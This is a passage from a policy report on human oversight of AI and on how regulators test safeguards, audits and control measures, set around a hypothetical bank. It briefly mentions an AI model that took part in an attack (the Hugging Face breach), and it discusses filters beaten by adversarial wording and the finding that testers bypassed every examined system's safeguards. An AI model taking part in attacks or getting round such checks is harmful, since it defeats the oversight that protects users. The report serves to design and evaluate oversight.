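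Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to follow automated advice, rather than excessive trust. Yet the AI influenced participants enough to reverse the direction of the gender bias.

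Participants in the experiment had only a few euros at stake and did not have to justify their choices to a rejected applicant, so real loan officers might take more care. They might also have less freedom, since professionals said in follow-up interviews that they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Joint Research Centre's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

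### Automation bias

Other experiments have found the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people rely too much on automated advice. In a University of Washington study, 528 people who screened job applicants mirrored the racial bias of simulated AI recommendations, even when that bias was moderate (HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*).

The size of the effect varies widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

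*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. The experts worked alone first and with AI advice at least two weeks later. The AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

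Training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

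A comparison of military cadets and civilians is more encouraging but also leaves the effect of training uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education on a task of identifying aircraft. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the relevant trials, against 9% for civilians. But the cadets were also better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, so they may have resisted bad advice because they knew the answer.

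The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people also have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a person may do worse with a very good system than with a less accurate one. At the bank, an officer who has agreed with 200 correct recommendations in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

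Better design can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested two prompts on 72 physicians with AI training. One reported the AI's general accuracy, and the other gave each recommendation a rating and a traffic-light colour. Together they raised diagnostic scores by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The colour was based on the average rating from three other language models, so it could be green for a wrong recommendation if all three made the same mistake.

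Asking people to decide before they see the AI's advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. This could strengthen an EU rule on remote biometric identification. According to VDE, the rule generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately. If both see the AI's suggested match before deciding, the same error may mislead them both.

### Does human oversight legitimise flawed systems?

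In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, which creates a false sense of security and shifts the blame from the agencies and suppliers that chose the system to the front-line staff who use it.

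A 2019 experimental study that Green co-wrote, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), supports the first point. People in the study judged pretrial cases with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities.

Green would replace this reliance on individuals with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review both before the agency could adopt the system. Under this approach, the bank would have to show how many wrong decisions its staff correct before it could cite their checks to defend an unreliable model.

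The main reply is that many overseers fail because their employers give them an impossible job. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that oversight works only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects these conditions to practical matters such as training, interface design, accountability and time pressure. If one officer has to approve 400 loans in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, while a proper check takes 20 minutes. If she does poorly under those conditions, we learn little about how well she could do with enough time.

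Evidence from lending supports this reply. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators and an algorithm made better decisions together than either did alone. Evaluators who could see the main reasons for the algorithm's recommendation did not disagree with it much more often than those who could not, but they were better at spotting when those reasons contradicted each other, according to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Their overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, so telling staff to be more sceptical would not be enough.

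In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that loan officers added more to profits when they collected information the AI lacked, such as impressions from talking to a business owner, and less when their own incentives conflicted with the lender's.

Green is right that a rule requiring "human review" provides little protection by itself. The EU AI Act goes somewhat further by requiring deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case. Institutional oversight would catch more bad systems before use, but someone still has to decide whether to suspend a system when an alarm goes off during use. These experiments tested people who reviewed individual recommendations, not managers making that decision.

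A regulator could address the problem of blame by making the manager who sets the workload responsible for it. At the bank, that manager would have to state how many cases each officer reviews, how long a proper check takes and how many errors the officers are likely to miss. If the manager allowed 72 seconds for a check that needs 20 minutes, the manager, not the loan officer, should sign to accept the remaining risk.

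## How a regulator can check that a safeguard works

The manager who signs off on the bank's remaining risk relies on error rates that her own staff measured. A regulator needs a way to check those figures, because the bank wants to keep lending and its supplier wants to keep selling the software.

| Who checks | When | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Before sale and after each change | It can see the code, the logs and every test result | It wants the system to pass |
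| An independent body | Before sale or on a schedule | It has less reason to overlook a failure | The company it checks often chooses and pays it |
| An authority's inspectors | At any time, often after a complaint | They can demand records and impose penalties | They can visit few companies and know each system less well |
| Investigators | After an incident | They see how the controls behaved in a real emergency | The harm has already happened |

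Investigations often produce the most convincing evidence. The regulators that investigated Knight Capital and Citigroup found missing limits and unread warnings that the firms' own checks had not corrected. But a regulator that relies on investigations is in effect testing the system on the public, so it also needs evidence from before the system goes into use.

### Which systems EU providers can assess themselves

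Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. Article 43 sets different procedures for different systems. Some involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out these assessments.

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other listed uses, apart from biometrics | The provider |
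| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, and otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law names, often a notified body |

The bank's supplier could therefore assess its own scoring software. It would check its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and sign a declaration that the software complies. VDE points out that the documentation must include an assessment of the human oversight measures. An authority can demand the documents later, so a false declaration carries some risk. But nobody outside the company has to test the software before the bank uses it on loan applications.

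### The European standards in late 2026

Harmonised standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They could supply many of the thresholds that the Act does not specify, but only one was ready by the summer of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first published standard in support of the Act. The standard covers quality management and became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

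Standards on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and bias had not been published by the end of July. The European Commission lists those on risk management, data quality and human oversight as still in development. The oversight standard, EN 18229-1, will also cover logging and transparency, and VDE expects it to include guidance on the competence overseers need.

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) links the standard to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which concerns how a provider organises its work. Meeting the standard therefore does not show that a safeguard works. A provider could follow good procedures and keep good records but still sell a system whose stop button fails, though the records would help an inspector find out why.

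The European Union acknowledges in the Digital Omnibus that delays to the standards and to national assessment arrangements made compliance harder than expected. If the standards are still missing when the postponed duties begin, providers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems unless the Commission writes its own specifications.

The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the work more open. Openness matters because the people who draft a standard may end up deciding how many wrong refusals are acceptable.

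### A test plan for each control

Until those standards exist, a regulator can ask for a written test plan that states what the safeguard is supposed to do, the test conditions, what the testers will measure, the pass mark and how often they will repeat the test. The bank's plan might look like this (the pass marks are invented).

| Control | Claim | Conditions | Measure | Pass mark | Repetition |
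|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit | The server refuses every automatic approval above $50,000 | Amounts around the limit, missing data, heavy traffic | Approvals that the server should have refused | None in 3,000 varied cases | After every update |
| Emergency stop | Automatic decisions end within a minute of the order | Unannounced, including busy hours and login failures | Time from the order to the last decision | 60 seconds in every drill | Monthly and after every update |
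| Anomaly detector | It detects a doubling of the error rate | Faults planted in a copy of the live data | Days until the alarm, and false alarms on clean data | Average delay of 10 working days over 30 faults | Yearly and after each new model |
| Bias filter | It keeps wrongful refusals similar across groups | A fresh random sample from each group | Gap in wrongful refusal rates | The 95% confidence interval stays within 5 percentage points of zero | Yearly and after each new model |

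Output limits are the easiest safeguard to test because a program can generate thousands of cases overnight. Testers should concentrate on the boundary, since a programmer can easily write "more than $50,000" where the specification requires "$50,000 or more". They should also test the limit with the information it depends on removed, as happened by accident at Citigroup, and look for a way around the server, such as an old payment screen that still accepts approvals.

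Emergency stops need unannounced drills, because if staff know the time in advance, the right manager will be at her desk with the instructions open. An inspector could pick the time and give the duty manager a realistic fault report, which would also test how long she takes to decide. The drill should continue until staff have taken over some cases, because a fast stop is of limited use if the fallback does not work.

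Engineers test a detector by planting a fault of known size and seeing whether the alarm goes off. At the bank, they could double the recorded pay of a fifth of applicants, using a copy of the live data so that no real person gets the wrong decision. They should not tell the monitoring team about the test. The inspector should choose some of the faults, because the bank's engineers will tend to plant the kinds they designed the detector to find.

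A bias filter needs to be tested on a fresh sample for a similar reason. If engineers try 20 corrections on the same 1,000 applications and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups, part of the improvement is due to chance. Testing that correction on new applications shows how much of the improvement remains.

The sample also has to be large. If the bank wrongly refuses about 25% of sound applicants in both groups, the test needs about 580 sound applicants from each group to estimate the gap to within 5 percentage points either way at 95% confidence. To find that many at the repayment rates used earlier, experienced staff would have to recheck about 970 applications from group A and 1,160 from group B. This would take about 710 hours, or 18 days for the bank's whole review team, which is why the plan includes this test yearly rather than monthly.

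### What a run of clean tests proves

A safeguard that passes every test may still fail sometimes. The earlier calculation, in which 299 clean tests showed an error rate below 1%, works for any number of independent tests. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting it at 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a safeguard passes n tests without a failure, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

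| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At one drill a month, the bank would need two and a half years for 30 drills. By then it would have updated its software about 60 times, so most of the drills would have tested a version no longer in use. More frequent testing catches faults sooner, as the earlier calculation on test intervals showed, but drills alone will never prove that a stop is highly reliable. The bank could run 3,000 automated stop tests on a copy of the system, then use the live drills to check that the copy behaves like the original.

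Requiring zero failures can also reject good safeguards. Suppose the regulator wants a failure rate below 0.1%, and an output limit fails only 0.01% of the time. That limit has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. Allowing one failure in about 4,740 tests gives the regulator the same confidence but lets this limit pass 92% of the time. Where tests are easy to run, a longer test that allows a small number of failures is fairer.

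The bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 30 applications 100 times is closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000. The provider must also report every attempt. A safeguard exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a provider that runs the test 14 times and hides the failures has about an even chance of getting at least one pass.

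### Why the bound fails against people who adapt

Suppose the filter on the bank's chatbot blocks every request for a forged payslip except one unusual wording, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test requests. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 random tests will miss it, and the bank could then report a failure rate below 0.1%. But a fraudster who finds that wording will get past the filter every time he uses it, and he may share it with others.

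Random failures and deliberate attacks need different tests. A useful test for attacks measures how much skill, time and money someone needs to get past the safeguard. The bank could hire ten experienced testers for 40 hours each, pay a bonus for every success and require them to try new approaches as the old ones fail.

If they find nothing in those 400 hours, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 0.0075 successes an hour. At that rate, 1,000 outsiders spending ten hours each could have up to 75 successes. This estimate assumes that the outsiders are no more skilled than the testers and do not share what they learn. A reproducible success is firmer evidence than finding nothing, because one is enough to disprove a claim that the filter is secure.

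The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It asks developers to say what their safeguards must achieve, describe how they work, gather evidence, including from serious attempts to defeat them, and explain why that evidence is sufficient. Developers should also plan further assessments after release, since new methods of attack will appear. By the end of 2025, the institute's testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined, although some newer systems took much longer.

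This approach is harder for regulators to apply because it produces an argument that experts must judge, rather than a score that an inspector can compare with a pass mark. China's fixed refusal rates are easier to enforce, but they measure how a model handles a stored list of questions. They are weak evidence of how it handles someone who rewrites a question until the model answers. A regulator could sensibly require both a fixed test, to catch poor filters with little effort, and adversarial tests for subjects where one successful attack could be disastrous.

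### Testing whether human oversight works

Regulators also have to choose between a quick check and a realistic one when they assess human oversight. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist might check whether the overseer has had training, has been warned about relying too much on AI, and has a stop button. This is quick, but the bank could tick every box even if its officers never caught an error.

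In an empirical test, officers use the system while testers measure whether they notice bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the decisions they should. At the bank, testers could mix 60 wrong recommendations with 1,140 correct ones. If half were wrong, the officers would soon become suspicious and do better than in ordinary work.

Suppose three officers share the cases equally and catch 42 of the 60 errors. Their detection rate is 70%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 81%. Detection rates may also differ between officers. If each reviewed cases containing 20 errors and they caught 19, 13 and 10, the third officer missed half. The test should also count correct recommendations that the officers overturn, because someone who rejected everything would catch all 60 errors.

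At 20 minutes a case, this one test takes 400 hours. The main objection to the empirical approach is that it takes so much work, which small companies would struggle most to do. Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need specialist skills, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that firm conclusions often require several studies. They also say it is unclear how often to repeat the studies, for instance after a software update or a change of staff.

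A less obvious danger of checklists is that, without concrete standards, a company can justify almost any form of oversight after the fact as the best one possible. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with an empirical test when the checklist does not give a clear enough result. That order seems risky, because a clear and favourable result is the most misleading kind and would not trigger a test. It would be better to decide when to test based on the level of risk. The bank could use the checklist for its chatbot, and test reviewers with planted errors wherever it cites human review as a reason to accept an unreliable loan model.

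### New York City's bias audit law

Even a good test protects people only if companies carry it out. Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. They must also notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no maximum gap between groups.

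*Null Compliance* (2024), a study led by Lucas Wright, examined 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit results and 13 had posted notices. The others did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law.

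The State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, found that enforcement was weak too. The city agency responsible relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. It also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of violation because rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them or how it scored everyone else. A register of the tools in use would reveal missing audits. Random inspections would also help. If inspectors thoroughly checked 60 randomly chosen employers and found no violations, they could conclude from the 3/n rule that fewer than about 5% of employers were breaking the law. At the rate the Comptroller's auditors found problems, inspectors would probably find a violation within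 the first few visits.

### Retesting after an update

Even a thorough audit covers only one version of a system. Srivastava proposes tying each piece of evidence to a configuration, so that the bank would repeat only the tests that a change affects.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any software update | Automated tests of the output limits, and a test of the emergency stop |
| A retrained loan model | Planted faults for the detector and a fresh bias sample, in addition to the tests for any update |
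| New officers or a heavier workload | The human oversight test |
| A new version of the hosted model behind the chatbot | The filter tests, including attempts to defeat the filter |

The last change is easy to miss because an outside company makes it. The bank's contract should require that company to give notice before replacing the model.

The FDA uses a more formal method for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer that expects to update its AI describes the planned changes when it first applies for approval. It also sets out how it will develop, test and introduce each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes go through the usual process.

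Similarly, the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The bank's supplier would approve its own plan for these changes, whereas FDA staff review the plan.

A plan for the bank might allow quarterly retraining on new repayment records if the new model passes the plan's tests. It would not cover adding a new data source or raising the $50,000 limit. It should also require the bank to compare each version with the original as well as the previous one. If each version may refuse up to 1 percentage point more of the sound applicants than the version before it, eight updates could raise the share refused from 25% to 33% without any update failing.

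These plans remove a reason to delay improvements. If a manufacturer had to wait months for approval to correct a known bias, it might leave the bias in place. But under these plans, the regulator judges future versions by the company's promise about how it will test them. The regulator could check whether the company keeps that promise by inspecting a few completed updates without notice.

### California's rules for AI auditors

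Independent auditors could carry out many of these checks. In September 2026, California passed two laws on who may serve as an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) contain the texts.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation for auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations | A public registry of AI auditors |
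| Deadline | The state must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 | The registry must open by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not sell audits of compliance with state law |
| Duty on AI companies to hire an auditor | None | None |
| Payment | Market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result | A reasonable fee does not by itself count as a conflict of interest |
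| Other independence rules | The auditor should not depend on the company for its operations or management | Auditors may not assess their own work or discuss a job with the company during the audit |
| Information for the public | Annual reports to the state on methods and on changes in governance or funding | Each auditor's registration details and procedures |

The governor has told state agencies to speed up work on both laws. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the SB 813 framework voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline an assessment.

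Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to take part. One would have given a certified developer a defence against injury claims, and a later one would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Removing the legal protection probably means fewer developers will volunteer, but it also makes a lenient certificate less valuable. That seems worth having fewer volunteers while nobody knows how good the auditors will be.

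Another amendment to SB 813, which changed the definition of an audit, may matter more. A draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The final version defines it as a check on the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could meet that definition by confirming that the company has a shutdown procedure, without shutting anything down. The state could still close this gap, because it must write the criteria for the verification organisations and can ask what tests they run.

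AB 1405 usefully requires the auditor's report to list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, along with any important evidence or access that was missing. However, the auditor gives this report to the company, and the law does not require either of them to publish it. A draft of the bill would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law forbids job talks only while the audit is under way. The 12-month gap now applies only to former employees who would audit something they had worked on.

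BSA, which represents software companies, opposed SB 813, arguing that policymakers should first decide where independent verification is needed. It warned that the state could favour particular tests before the field has matured, and that companies might feel they need a state-designated auditor even where other checks suit them better. The warning about immature tests is reasonable, but New York's experience suggests a problem with waiting, because a city gets few useful results when it requires audits before deciding who must have them and what they must show.

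### When the company pays its auditor

Neither law changes who chooses the auditor. Even if its fee does not depend on a favourable result, an auditor with five equal clients loses a fifth of its income if one leaves. To keep a client, it might accept a narrower test or describe a serious fault as an area for improvement, without falsifying anything.

Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories, Lost Coast Outpost reports. An auditor that offends a laboratory may not get access to its next model.

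METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows this dependence in practice. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. Few nonprofits could have paid for that access themselves, and OpenAI could have declined to provide it. The model METR used also came from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so it might have overlooked the same things. None of this shows that METR's findings were wrong.

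In November 2026, the California governor's expert panel recommended going further than the two laws. The governor now wants to require independent testing throughout training, development and use. The state would license the verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. The panel also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them hire their own.

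If the state assigned auditors, an auditor that reported a serious fault would not lose its next job as a result. The company could still pay for the audit through a fee set by the state. The main difficulty is that few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some may already have ties to the company they would have to assess. The state would also need enough expertise to match auditors to systems. Developers would have to show confidential code to an auditor they did not choose, though strict secrecy rules could address much of that concern.

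An independent auditor may still be incompetent, so the state could test auditors the way the bank tests its anomaly detector, by giving them a system with several known faults and counting how many they find. It could also repeat a random sample of completed audits, much as New York's Comptroller did with the city's reviews. An auditor that reported one problem where a second team found 17 would have to explain the difference before its next assignment.
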